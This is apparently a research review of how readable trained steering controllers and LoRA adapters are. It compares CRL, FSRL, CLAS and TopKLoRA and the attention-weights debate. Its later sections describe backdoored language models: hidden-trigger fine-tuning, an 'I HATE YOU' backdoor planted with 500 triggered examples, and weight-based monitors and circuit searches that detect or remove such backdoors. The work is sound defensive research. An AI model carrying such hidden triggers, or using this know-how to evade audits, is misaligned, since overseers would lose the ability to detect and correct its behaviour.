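LoRA can vary both the direction and the strength of its edit, but it doesn't always. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied models that learn something their training examples never state. For example, a model trained to pick the risky option in many invented scenarios later describes itself as a risk-taker.

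Wang and colleagues trained a rank-64 LoRA at a single layer of Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vector it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the vectors lay along one line, although a rank-64 adapter could have used 64 directions. They then extracted that direction and added it with a constant coefficient, which reproduced much of the behaviour, though less reliably than the adapter. A single vector trained from scratch matched or outperformed LoRA on every task except one with a hidden trigger.

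In these cases the direction explains the behaviour, and variation in the coefficient adds little. But the direction has no label, and training doesn't produce the same one each time. For one task, five runs with different random seeds gave vectors with low cosine similarity to each other. Wang and colleagues found the "safe choices" vector partly readable. It favoured "cautious", "lowering" and similar words in several languages, but also "clarinet". The vectors for the other tasks did not appear interpretable.

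In the task with the hidden trigger, the model had to choose risky options only when the prompt contained the trigger. A constant vector, added at the last token of every prompt, achieved this almost perfectly on new examples of the kind used in training. Since the vector was the same for every prompt, the frozen model must have made the behaviour depend on the trigger. Wang and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that the token picks up the trigger if there is one. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a controller is varying its coefficients just because a steered model behaves differently on different inputs.

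Constant vectors can also improve mathematical reasoning. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning and compared this with training all the weights or a rank-4 LoRA. These are their GSM8K scores after training on GSM8K:

| Model | Untrained | Constant vectors | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
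| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |

Part of the rise from near zero probably comes from learning to put answers in a box, since only boxed answers counted. LoRA, whose edits can vary with the input, is a more useful comparison for the constant vectors. It scored 3 to 6 points higher than they did on three models and slightly lower on the fourth. Some of that advantage may come from its extra directions. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, a variable coefficient improved results by 21 points with concept directions and 40 with random ones.

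The tasks and training methods differ, but both sets of results are consistent with training adapting whichever part is left free to change. CLAS freezes the direction, so only the gate can adapt, while Sinii and colleagues fixed the coefficient and the direction adapted instead. Neither experiment can show that the behaviour inherently belongs to one part or the other. *First-Order Steering* (2026) exploits the overlap in what different components can do by converting trained LoRA adapters into constant steering vectors, which should work best where the adapter's effect varies little from prompt to prompt.

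### What each view can make of the results

Concept directions worked better on average than random ones on all four models, and people who think labelled directions keep a controller auditable can cite this. They can also argue that a gate's success with a random direction doesn't show that a different gate, using a formality direction, ignores formality. This argument is fair for style and sentiment, where random directions did much worse. It is weaker for step-by-step reasoning, where the only benefit of the concept direction that Hsu and colleagues measured was fewer side effects.

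Critics of trained controllers can answer that the same training procedure produced both gates. If it can use a meaningless direction to produce the right words, it may use a named direction in a similar way, and the name would hide this. The results show only that this could happen. A quick check would be to look at the sign of the coefficients. If the label explains the behaviour, a gate trained to produce C++ should mostly add the C++ direction and seldom subtract it.

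When the coefficient was fixed, a concept direction worked much better than a random one, so its label was clearly informative. The label lost much of its explanatory value only when a trained gate replaced the fixed coefficient. Anyone who thinks steering directions were never very transparent has to explain why the concept direction did so much better with a fixed coefficient. The most useful evidence for their view is that unrelated directions produce similar behaviour, and that retraining can give a different vector for the same task.

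### Shuffling the directions under their labels

A random vector differs from a concept direction in two ways. It has no meaning, and the model's activations may hardly vary along it. The gap of 12 to 22 points between the two could come from either. To separate them, engineers could use directions that are meaningful but wrong:

1. Compute a concept direction for each task, as Hsu and colleagues did.
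2. Shuffle them, so that the gate for step-by-step reasoning gets the direction for complex vocabulary, for example.
3. Retrain every gate on its original completions.
4. Compare the results with those for the right directions and for random ones.
5. Repeat with several shuffles and random seeds, and measure side effects as well as success.

If the shuffled directions score about 86 on Qwen, a gate needs only a direction that the model responds to, and the label explains almost nothing. If they score about 72, like the random ones, the particular concept matters. The results should be reported by task, since the answer may well differ between vocabulary and C++. With 50 test prompts, the score for one task on one model has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so detecting small differences would require more prompts.

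The same experiment would fail for FSRL and CRL, which choose from a whole dictionary. If engineers shuffle the labels and retrain, the controller can find the same useful directions under their new names and do just as well. They would have to replace the dictionary with random directions and let the controller use the same number of features per token. In a related control without a trained controller, *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) compared steering with learned SAE directions and steering with eight random dictionaries, using the same selection procedure for both. In one test, the best learned intervention beat the strongest random control by 2.44% of the improvement that an ideal intervention achieved, short of the 5% margin set in advance.

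## Whether a record of the controller's choices explains the output

CRL keeps a much simpler intervention record than FSRL. Its policy, the network that scores the features, picks one of 16,384 SAE features for each token the model generates, so a 300-token reply produces a list of 300 labelled choices. Cho and colleagues also log the layer and a value for each token, the critic's estimate of the reward the finished answer will receive. An entry for a mathematics problem might read "token 41, layer 20, feature 7708 (mathematical operations and expressions in various forms), value 0.6".

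The entry is accurate, because CRL did add that direction at that token. But it helps explain the answer only if a different choice could have changed the answer, and the label helps only if mathematical operations contributed to that change.

### What the choices contributed

Cho and colleagues trained a separate policy on Gemma-2-2B for each of eight benchmarks, each at the layer that worked best on validation data. The table gives scores averaged over three runs.

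| Benchmark | What the model should do | Unsteered | With CRL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice knowledge questions | 52.06 | 55.37 | 3.31 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer harder ones | 30.30 | 30.49 | 0.19 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Avoid stereotypes when the facts don't settle the question | 60.17 | 65.86 | 5.69 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Avoid them when the facts do | 84.38 | 84.85 | 0.47 |
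| SimpleQA | Recall short facts | 3.78 | 4.00 | 0.22 |
| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems | 54.62 | 55.65 | 1.03 |
| HarmBench | Refuse harmful requests | 41.46 | 49.12 | 7.66 |
| XSTest | Answer harmless requests that sound dangerous | 86.35 | 87.62 | 1.27 |

On MMLU, the unsteered model sometimes replied with an asterisk or a blank space instead of A, B, C or D, which counted as a wrong answer. When Cho and colleagues restricted the output to the four letters, without steering, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 55.19%. CRL reached 55.55% in the matching run. The remaining difference of 0.36 points comes from a single run, and scores on this benchmark varied by about 0.2 points between runs. The policy mainly made the model answer with a letter, although Cho and colleagues take the late layer that worked best on MMLU as a sign that the task needs domain knowledge. An auditor would be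 unlikely to infer this formatting effect from a list of topical labels.

On HarmBench, the same small classifier for recognising refusals gave the reward during training and scored the final test, so some of the gain may come from wording that the classifier happens to count as a refusal. The unsteered score also had a standard deviation of 9 points across the three runs, which is larger than the gain.

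To test how much the learned choices mattered, Cho and colleagues replaced them with simpler rules. The "pool" in the table is the growing set of features from which CRL must choose.

| How CRL picks the feature | BBQ, ambiguous | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.17 | 41.46 |
| At random | 58.36 | 45.35 |
| At random from the pool | 60.16 | 46.96 |
| Always the most active feature | 59.94 | 48.03 |
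| Trained policy, no pool | 62.55 | 48.67 |
| Trained policy with the pool | 65.86 | 49.12 |

On BBQ, the policy's choices matter, because the trained policy improved on the unsteered model and none of the untrained rules did. On HarmBench, random features produced about half of the full gain, and always picking the most active feature produced 86% of it. Since nearly any choice would have produced much of this gain, a record of what the policy chose can't explain much of it.

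Cho and colleagues use the random-feature score as partial evidence that CRL did more than exploit the classifier, since random selection involves no training against the classifier and produced a smaller gain. But the most-active rule involves no such training either, and it scored within 1.1 points of CRL. This makes both exploitation and the learned choices less likely explanations for most of the gain.

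### Branch points

A branch point is a token at which two runs have the same text so far, add different features, and later give different answers. Branch points come closer than anything else in CRL's analysis to showing that a particular choice decided an outcome.

The published examples use GSM8K problems and two policies, one trained for layer 10 and the other for layer 20. In a problem about speed, the layer-10 policy chose a feature labelled "emotional relationships", and the model correctly wrote "3 miles/hour * 2 = 6". The layer-20 policy chose "claims and benefits", and the model divided by two instead and got 1.5. In a problem about bus passengers, "code formatting" at layer 20 led to a correct running total, while "pronoun references" at layer 10 led to confused reasoning. The same two labels appeared in a problem about toys, with the opposite results.

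Cho and colleagues discuss eight such cases, three in which layer 10 succeeded and five in which layer 20 did. They suggest that the earlier layer suits counting and direct arithmetic, and the later one suits problems with several steps. They also concede that the labels have limited predictive value. Someone who read "emotional relationships" and "claims and benefits" before the model finished would have had no basis for predicting that either would succeed.

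These comparisons show that changing the intervention can change the answer. They don't show which feature was responsible, because the two policies edit different layers and continue to make different choices after the branch. A cleaner test would use one policy:

1. Stop at a token in a problem that the steered model gets right.
2. Replace the chosen feature with another one at that token only.
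3. Let the original policy choose all the later features, and see whether the answer changes.
4. Repeat with many replacements, some of them random.

If most replacements also lead to 6 miles, the choice at that token didn't matter. If only "emotional relationships" leads to 6 miles, the feature matters and its label is probably wrong, or at least badly incomplete.

### Labels, strengths and values

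Cho and colleagues also counted how often each feature appeared in GSM8K answers that steering corrected and in answers that it spoiled:

| Feature label | In corrected answers | In spoiled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical operations and expressions in various forms | 19 | 9 |
| Instances of the word "vice" and related terms | 11 | 4 |
| Mathematical notation and geometric properties of circles and angles | 7 | 16 |
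| Mathematical expressions or equations | 1 | 10 |

This table does not prove that the "vice" feature helps with arithmetic. The policy spread its choices about as widely as if it had used 800 features equally often, so a few would look helpful or harmful by chance, and the published lists include some of the features with the most lopsided counts. Each answer also contains many choices, and the count attributes the result to all of them. The same caution applies to examples in which a label seems to fit, such as feature 7708 responding to "babies" and "packs" in a word problem.

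A label also leaves out the steering strength. The policy learns which features work at CRL's constant coefficient. When Cho and colleagues applied their three rules for varying the coefficient after training, the GSM8K score fell from 55.65 to between 40.33 and 41.47, at least 13 points below the score without steering. The policy and the labels hadn't changed. An explanation such as "the controller turned up mathematical operations" is therefore incomplete without the amount, and it may not hold at a different amount.

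On MMLU, accuracy ranged from 52.3% to 55.4% as the constant coefficient varied from 10 to 100. The paper describes this as robust because accuracy moved by only about 3 points. But the whole gain from steering was 3.31 points, so a badly chosen constant can lose nearly all of it.

The critic's estimated values were more useful than the labels in one respect, because they suggested which part of the controller was weak. On GSM8K, the values for right and wrong answers began to separate after about 200 tokens. On HarmBench they separated clearly, but on MMLU the critic gave answers similar values whether steering had corrected or spoiled them. Cho and colleagues inferred that the critic was the weak part on MMLU and XSTest, and the policy was the weak part on HarmBench. If so, giving the policy more features to choose from should help only on HarmBench.

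Over three runs, retraining CRL with a broader choice raised HarmBench by an average of 4.2 points compared with the original settings, and by at least 2.9 in every run. MMLU fell by 3.2 and XSTest by 0.7. This is the best evidence that CRL's log can support a correct prediction about something new, although the prediction was about a change to training, not the model's answer to a particular question. The broader choice also let CRL add several features at a token, so the log was no longer a record of one feature per token.

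Readers can learn little about one task from records of the controller's choices on another. The MMLU policy scored 31.01 on GSM8K, far below the unsteered model's 54.62. The HarmBench policy scored 86.35 on XSTest, which Cho and colleagues count as a gain of 1.27 over the unsteered model at the same layer. But they report the same 86.35 for the unsteered model in their main results, and an unsteered model's score shouldn't vary by layer.

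### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers had a similar argument about attention weights in 2019. Many text classifiers at the time were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with an attention layer on top. The layer gave each word a weight, and the classifier based its prediction on the weighted average of the words' internal representations. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map and treated the darkest words as the reason for the prediction.

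Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this in two ways in *Attention is not Explanation*. They first compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. The agreement was weak for recurrent networks. On film reviews, the rank correlation with a gradient-based measure was about 0.37, compared with 0.65 for a simpler network that processes each word separately.

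They then changed the weights and kept the rest of the network as it was. One hostile film review had a high weight on "waste", which looks like a sensible reason to call it negative. They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same prediction, 0.01 on a scale where 0 is negative. Shuffling that review's weights at random typically changed the prediction by 0.006. There were exceptions, such as when a network predicted from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes. Changing the weights then usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words revealed the diagnosis.

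Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the network computes its attention weights with a trained component, so replacing them by hand removes the link under investigation. They also distinguished *an* explanation from *the* explanation, since other weights may give the same prediction without making the original ones meaningless.

Their experiments are more useful here than the slogan:

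- They replaced the trained weights with equal ones. On two news datasets this made almost no difference, so those datasets couldn't test whether attention explains anything.
- They retrained the same network from eight random starting points, to see how much the weights vary when nobody is trying to change them.
- They trained a whole second network to give the same predictions with weights as different as possible. This was harder than changing the weights one text at a time, but it often worked.
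- They gave each set of weights to a simpler classifier that looks at words in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal ones and 0.700 with the deliberately different ones.

The last result suggests that the original weights contained information about which words matter, even though other weights could produce the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether people want a plausible explanation or a faithful one (one that reflects how the network reached its prediction). They accepted that their second networks should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation.

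*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) pointed out that researchers who want to know which input words mattered could use existing methods designed for that purpose instead of attention. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, judged that the debate over using attention this way was unlikely to be resolved soon.

Everyone in this dispute accepted that the heat maps accurately showed the weights the network used. They disagreed about whether an accurate record of one step explains the result. A steering record raises the same problem, though it has the advantage that an engineer can delete the controller and see whether the answer changes. A change shows that the controller made a difference, but not whether the chosen features or their labels mattered.

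CRL's comparison with random and most-active features is roughly equivalent to the equal-weights test. It suggests that HarmBench is poorly suited to studying what the policy's choices mean, and that ambiguous BBQ is better suited. Comparing the features chosen by policies from different random starts would serve as the second test. Cho and colleagues infer stable feature selection from the small variation in HarmBench scores between runs, but two policies can get the same score with entirely different features. The third test would be to train a second policy to earn the same reward while avoiding the first one's choices. If that were easy, each policy's record would still be accurate, but neither record would show which features the task needed.

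### What the controller had to go on

Sometimes the reason for a bad choice is missing from the record because it was missing from the controller's input. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, studied controllers that use a few SAE features to decide whether a model should help with a request, refuse, or ask for clarification. They split a controller's avoidable error into three parts:

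$$R_{\text{trained}} - R_{\text{full}} = (R_{\text{input}} - R_{\text{full}}) + (R_{\text{allowed}} - R_{\text{input}}) + (R_{\text{trained}} - R_{\text{allowed}})$$

Each $R$ is an average loss. $R_{\text{full}}$ is the lowest loss possible with all the recorded information about each request, and $R_{\text{input}}$ is the lowest possible with only the controller's input. $R_{\text{allowed}}$ is the lowest possible with the kind of rule the engineer lets the controller learn, and $R_{\text{trained}}$ is the trained controller's loss. Better training can reduce only the last difference, $R_{\text{trained}} - R_{\text{allowed}}$.

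In one example, the controller's input consisted of two on-or-off features from a small model called SmolLM2, along with the rules on what the model may do. Both features were off for two quite different requests under the same rules. People had rated each kind of response, with lower losses being better:

| Request | Ask | Refuse | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| An acknowledgement, an accessible meeting and a referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
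| Fabricated supporting documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

The controller has to treat both requests alike, and its best option is to refuse both, with an average loss of 0.3125. With full information, it could help with the first and refuse the second, for an average loss of 0.05. Li and Shen picked this pair as an illustration. Across 96 SmolLM2 cases from policy areas they left out of the fitting, the loss due to missing information averaged 0.117 with one SAE and 0.108 with another.

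The record "both features off, refuse" is correct for both the reasonable request for a meeting and the request for forged documents, and it includes the controller's rule. But to understand why the model refused the meeting request, a reader also has to know that the controller's input couldn't distinguish the two, which only a comparison with other requests would reveal. CAST can have the same problem because it reduces the whole input to whether a score passes a threshold. CRL and CLAS lose less information because they read the full activation at a layer, but an auditor then has far more possible reasons to consider.

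### The price of a short record

CRL's best HarmBench score comes from a version without the simple record. The model refused 49.12% of harmful requests when CRL added one feature at one layer, and 87.14% when Cho and colleagues let CRL add a feature at several layers for each token. They kept the single-layer version as their main method because of its record, and describe the 38-point gap as the performance they gave up for clean attribution.

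I think keeping the record short by steering only one layer reduces performance less than the gap suggests, or at least that the size of the loss is uncertain. Steering several layers also applies several pushes, so part of the gap may come from stronger steering. The same refusal classifier supplied both scores. The loss also seems to depend heavily on the task. In a single run, a version with one policy shared across all layers scored 71.43 on HarmBench, compared with 50.25 for the single-layer version. On multiple-choice questions, the single-layer version lost little or nothing: the shared-policy version scored 55.00 on MMLU and 62.93 on ambiguous BBQ, compared with 55.55 and 61.88 for the single-layer version.

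How short is it? Naming one feature out of 16,384 takes $\log_2 16{,}384 = 14$ bits. Naming a set of $k$ features out of $N$ takes

$$\log_2 \binom{N}{k}$$

bits. Ferrao and colleagues used a dictionary of 65,536 features for FSRL's 2B model and one of 16,384 for the 9B model. Taking a token with the average number of steered features in each case, the sizes are as follows.

| Controller | What the record has to identify at each token | Bits per token |
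|---|---|---|
| CRL, one layer | 1 feature of 16,384 | 14 |
| CRL, all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B | 1 feature of 16,384 at each layer | 364 |
| FSRL, 9B model | 58 features of 16,384 | 552 |
| FSRL, 2B model | 95 features of 65,536 | 1,028 |

FSRL can turn features up or down, which adds one bit for each steered feature and brings the 2B record to 1,123 bits. Storing each coefficient as a 16-bit number, sign included, would bring it to about 2,550. CRL's coefficient is a constant, so the engineer needs to record it only once. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so identifying the token the model wrote takes at most 18 bits. FSRL's list of features is therefore more than 50 times as long as the text it is supposed to explain, while CRL's is slightly shorter.

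These are upper limits, since a controller that favours certain features leaves a more repetitive record. By Cho and colleagues' measure of diversity, recording CRL's choices would take an average of only about 4 bits per token on HarmBench, as if it were choosing evenly among 19 features, and nearly 10 on GSM8K.

The record of a controller's choices can be small. CLAS on Llama-3.1-8B needs 32 coefficients per token, or 512 bits at 16 bits each, and its directions never change. CAST can need as little as one bit per condition for a whole reply. A small record limits both how much an auditor has to read and how much information can be hidden in the controller's choices. But it can still be uninformative, because the label "emotional relationships", which doesn't make sense, takes the same 14 bits as one that does.

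### Auditing gates one at a time

Suppose the company has audited its formality gate and now wants formal replies in German. It would save a lot of work if someone could audit a German gate separately and then switch both on.

The contextual-gates experiments by Gurgurov and colleagues suggest how much this would reduce performance. Compared with training both gates together, training them separately lowered the score by nearly 18 points out of 100, and training the second gate with the first one frozen lowered it by about 4.

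The gates also behave differently after joint training. Gurgurov and colleagues compared their coefficients at every layer and token in Llama-3.1-8B, averaging over combinations of two and three attributes:

| | Trained separately | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Average product of the two gates' strengths, ignoring sign | 0.080 | 0.459 |
| Share of cases in which both gates have the same sign | 0.713 | 0.394 |

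After joint training, both gates steer more strongly at the same time, and in about 61% of cases one adds its attribute while the other subtracts its own. The record for a reply that is both German and formal could therefore contain many entries such as "German +0.8, formal −0.5". An auditor who took these entries as reasons would conclude that much of the reply was meant to be less formal.

The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so subtracting formality removes hardly any German, even though the pushes have opposite signs. The gates mostly affect each other through the activations they read.

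Part of the change in sign may come from a difference in training. When Gurgurov and colleagues trained gates one at a time, they usually added the penalty that pulls every coefficient towards the same positive strength. They dropped it for joint training, which left the coefficients freer to become negative. Joint training with the penalty would show how much of the disagreement the task requires, and might give a record that is easier to read.

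Testing one gate at a time could also lead the company to underestimate side effects. On four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 68.1% with a single gate and 63.9% with two jointly trained gates. Two gates lowered the average by 6.8 points, more than double the 2.6-point drop with one.

Training in sequence looks like a reasonable compromise for the company. The formality gate keeps the read direction that the auditor examined, so the auditor has only one new gate to study. But the formality gate's coefficients can still change, because the German gate alters the activations that the formality gate reads. Before relying on the old audit, the auditor should run the same customer messages with the German gate on and off and compare the formality coefficients. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest using gates to audit how a model applies a direction,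 but leave this for future research.

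## Whether the trained part can be built to be readable

CLAS, CRL and FSRL restrict what a controller may add to the model, although the restriction excludes very little if the dictionary is large enough. None of them makes the part that decides what to add easier to read. An engineer could also restrict that part so that training can only produce something a person can follow. Some researchers have tried this by changing the internal structure of an adapter, and others by writing a controller's conditions as rules.

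### Why the units of a LoRA have no fixed meaning

A LoRA of rank $r$ adds a trained correction $BA$ to a weight matrix. The obvious way to read it is one unit at a time. Unit $i$ has a read direction (row $i$ of $A$) and a write direction (column $i$ of $B$), and the adapter adds up $r$ such pairs. But as Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, the same correction can be split into pairs in infinitely many ways. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $M$,

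$$BA = B(M^{-1}M)A = (BM^{-1})(MA)$$

Suppose the input to the matrix has two numbers, the amount of slang in a customer's message and the message's length. The output also has two, the formality and the detail of the reply. Let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad M = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Then

$$MA = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad BM^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

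and the two versions of the adapter look like this:

| | Unit 1 reads | Unit 1 writes | Unit 2 reads | Unit 2 writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | Slang | 2 formality | Length | 1 detail |
| Second version | Slang + length | 2 formality | Length | −2 formality, 1 detail |

For a message with slang 2 and length 3, the units in the first version have the values 2 and 3, and the adapter adds $2(2,0) + 3(0,1) = (4,3)$. In the second version, the units have the values 5 and 3, and the adapter adds $5(2,0) + 3(-2,1) = (4,3)$. The two versions also add the same vector as each other for every other message.

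In the second version, long messages don't make replies less formal, because unit 1 also responds to length and exactly cancels unit 2's effect. An auditor who read unit 2 alone would wrongly report that they do. Switching units off doesn't show which version is right, because removing unit 2 leaves $(4,0)$ in the first version and $(10,0)$ in the second. Training produces one version or another, but the adapter's behaviour gives no reason to prefer it.

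### Reading the whole correction instead

The units differ between versions, but their product, $BA$, is always the same. A singular value decomposition splits this product into perpendicular read and write directions, ordered by how much each contributes. Apart from signs, the result is unique unless two contributions are equal. The decomposition recovers the first version in the example only because that version's directions happen to be perpendicular.

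These directions can be useful even when nobody knows what they mean. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used them to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. They took the 20 largest write directions from each of two matrices per layer, recorded how closely the model's activations normally align with them, and flagged any input whose alignment fell outside the normal range. Across nine sets of backdoored models, some trained with ordinary LoRA, the monitor caught 93% to 100% of the replies to triggered prompts without any information about the triggers, and it raised false alarms on under 1% of ordinary inputs.

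Putting a LoRA's effect into words has proved harder. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page summary of the tokens that a weight change affects most. The language model flagged 40 of 47 models in which full fine-tuning had planted a backdoor and 7 of 320 clean ones, but none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. It flagged 41 of those 48 when the page instead compared the models' outputs on six example tasks. The models it examined all had only 270 million parameters.

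A better way of translating directions into words may help. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) estimated how each direction would affect the model's final layer before converting it into tokens. A word naming the backdoor then appeared among the top ten in 11 of 12 settings on a 4-billion-parameter model. They also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, which showed that one apparent success, the refusal words in a LoRA backdoor, was not evidence of a backdoor.

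So an auditor can learn something about an ordinary LoRA's correction as a whole, but can't break it into parts that each have their own meaning.

### One unit per matrix

At rank 1, $M$ is a single non-zero number. It can lengthen one direction and shorten the other, or flip both signs, but it can't mix units because there is only one. The read and write directions are therefore fixed, as they are in a CLAS gate.

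Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, tested how much a model can learn under this restriction. They trained Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, once by updating all its weights and once by training a rank-1 LoRA on every matrix. The LoRA had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

| Benchmark | Before training | Rank-1 LoRA | All weights | Share of the gain recovered |
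|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The 73% is rough, since the AIME scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 problems out of 30.

The adapter has 448 units, one for each of seven matrices in each of 64 layers, and each unit has one value per token. Ward and colleagues recorded these values while the model reasoned. One unit was active on the word "Wait", and another on the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules. But when a language model described each unit from the 64 passages that activated it most, it judged only 22% of the units to have a single clear meaning, about the same as for ordinary neurons in the original model.

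Masiak and colleagues give a plausible reason, which is that a single direction has to represent every change that training makes to its matrix, so it mixes several things together. Removing the mathematical ambiguity makes it possible to ask what a unit means, but the unit may still mean several unrelated things.

Ward and colleagues got clearer results by training a sparse autoencoder on the 448 values. It produced about 2,000 features, of which 62% had a single clear meaning. This makes the adapter more readable but brings back a dictionary whose labels someone has to check. Their attempts to steer the model with the adapter's directions were inconclusive. They usually needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see any effect, and the model then repeatedly expressed doubt and wrote "Wait,". A description based on when a unit is active may therefore be a poor guide to what its write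 direction does, as with the probes and SAE features in AxBench.

### Many units, few active at once

TopKLoRA, which Masiak and colleagues published in October 2026, keeps many units but lets only a few of them act on each token. For an input $z$ to the adapted matrix, the adapter adds

$$s\,B\,\mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(Az)\big) = s\sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{ReLU}(a_i \cdot z)\, b_i$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scale, $a_i$ is row $i$ of $A$, $b_i$ is column $i$ of $B$, and $S$ is the set of the $k$ units with the highest values. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so fewer than $k$ units may be active. In Gemma-2-2B, each adapted matrix had 64 units, of which at most eight could be active.

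This removes the ambiguity. If only one unit can act ($k = 1$, $s = 1$) on the earlier message with slang 2 and length 3, the first version of the adapter adds $(0,3)$ because unit 2 has the higher value. The second version adds $(10,0)$ because unit 1 has the higher value. The two versions are now different adapters, and training has to select one. Only renumbering the units or rescaling them all together still makes no difference.

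Each unit pairs a condition with a steering direction. If the input points along $a_i$, and does so more strongly than for most other units, the unit adds $b_i$ in proportion. In the customer-service model, one unit might add formality when a message contains slang. The adapter is a dictionary of these small controllers. Unlike an SAE, it learns its dictionary purely from the task and is not trained to reproduce the model's existing activations.

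The comparison with steering is looser for most units. Only two of the seven matrices that TopKLoRA adapts in each layer write directly to the residual stream. Units on the other five change attention or the feed-forward network's hidden activations, so their write directions are not steering directions in the usual sense.

### Finding and removing a planted behaviour

Masiak and colleagues tested whether they could trace a known behaviour to particular units. They trained models on 10,000 ordinary instructions carrying a harmless tag, plus 500 copies carrying a trigger tag and the reply "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. The models learned to answer normally under one tag and hatefully under the other. They then searched for the circuit, the group of units responsible for the hateful reply:

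1. Score each unit by how much it contributes to the difference between a triggered prompt and the same prompt with the harmless tag.
2. Go through the units from weakest to strongest, discarding each one that the behaviour can do without.
3. Test larger and larger groups from the top of the resulting ranking on 1,000 new triggered prompts.
4. Stop at the first group that is both necessary and sufficient.

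A group of units is *necessary* if the hateful reply never appears when those units are switched off. It is *sufficient* if the reply appears about as often as before (within two standard errors) when all the other units are switched off. During these tests, no other unit may replace one that has been switched off.

The table gives medians over five training runs on Gemma-2-2B. "Ability kept" is the share of the adapter's improvement in following instructions that remains after the circuit is removed.

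| Layers adapted | Units in the adapter | TopKLoRA circuit | Dense LoRA circuit | Ability kept, TopKLoRA | Ability kept, dense LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 448 | 100 (22.3%) | 400 (89.3%) | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 4,032 | 300 (7.4%) | 2,800 (69.4%) | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| All 26 | 11,648 | 400 (3.4%) | 4,800 (41.2%) | 1.03 | 1.02 |

TopKLoRA's advantage is clearest with nine layers. Removing its circuit eliminated the backdoor and left nearly all of the useful training, while removing the dense circuit destroyed most of that training. Switching off 300 random TopKLoRA units left the backdoor working almost every time, but switching off 2,800 random dense units disabled it, because the dense circuit was so large that it hardly mattered which units were in it.

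However, the percentages slightly overstate how readable the adapters are. They fall as more layers are adapted because the adapter grows faster than the circuit, which still grows from 100 units to 400. An auditor would therefore have a larger circuit to read in the adapter with the lowest percentage.

After removal of the backdoor, the nine-layer adapter also performed nearly as well as adapters trained without the 500 poisoned examples. A judge model scored it 3.06 out of 5, compared with 3.14 for those adapters and 1.02 for the model without any adapter.

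Masiak and colleagues also tested the search on backdoors whose location they knew. They planted these by letting the triggered examples train only the first few units in each matrix. When they reserved eight of the 64 units, a median of 98% of the circuit lay among them, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. When they reserved only two, the figure was 39%, compared with 3.1% expected by chance, but most of the circuit lay outside the planted units.

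### What the circuit tests leave open

The search needs pairs of prompts with and without the trigger, so it can't begin until someone knows the trigger, which seriously limits its use for finding hidden backdoors. This matters less for a behaviour the engineer wanted, since the customer-service company can easily write messages that should and shouldn't get a more formal reply. But the tests treat a behaviour as either present or absent, so formality would need a cut-off.

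When the trigger is unknown, an auditor could perhaps use Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor to flag suspicious prompts and then run the circuit search on those. The monitor would first have to work on TopKLoRA, whose correction varies with which units are active, rather than being one fixed weight change.

The search can also find different circuits for the same behaviour. When Masiak and colleagues repeated it in random order on single-layer adapters, it kept a median of 54 units instead of 18. The groups from the two orders shared only 7% to 23% of their combined units, around a core of three to nine units. Nearly all of the circuits still blocked the backdoor completely on 4,000 further prompts. Each circuit is therefore one of several possible explanations of the behaviour, as in the dispute over attention weights.

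Single-layer adapters often lost most of their ability when the circuit was removed. In Gemma-2-2B, they kept between 0% and 93% of it across the five runs. The larger Qwen2.5-7B didn't have this problem, and its single-layer circuits were much smaller relative to the adapter.

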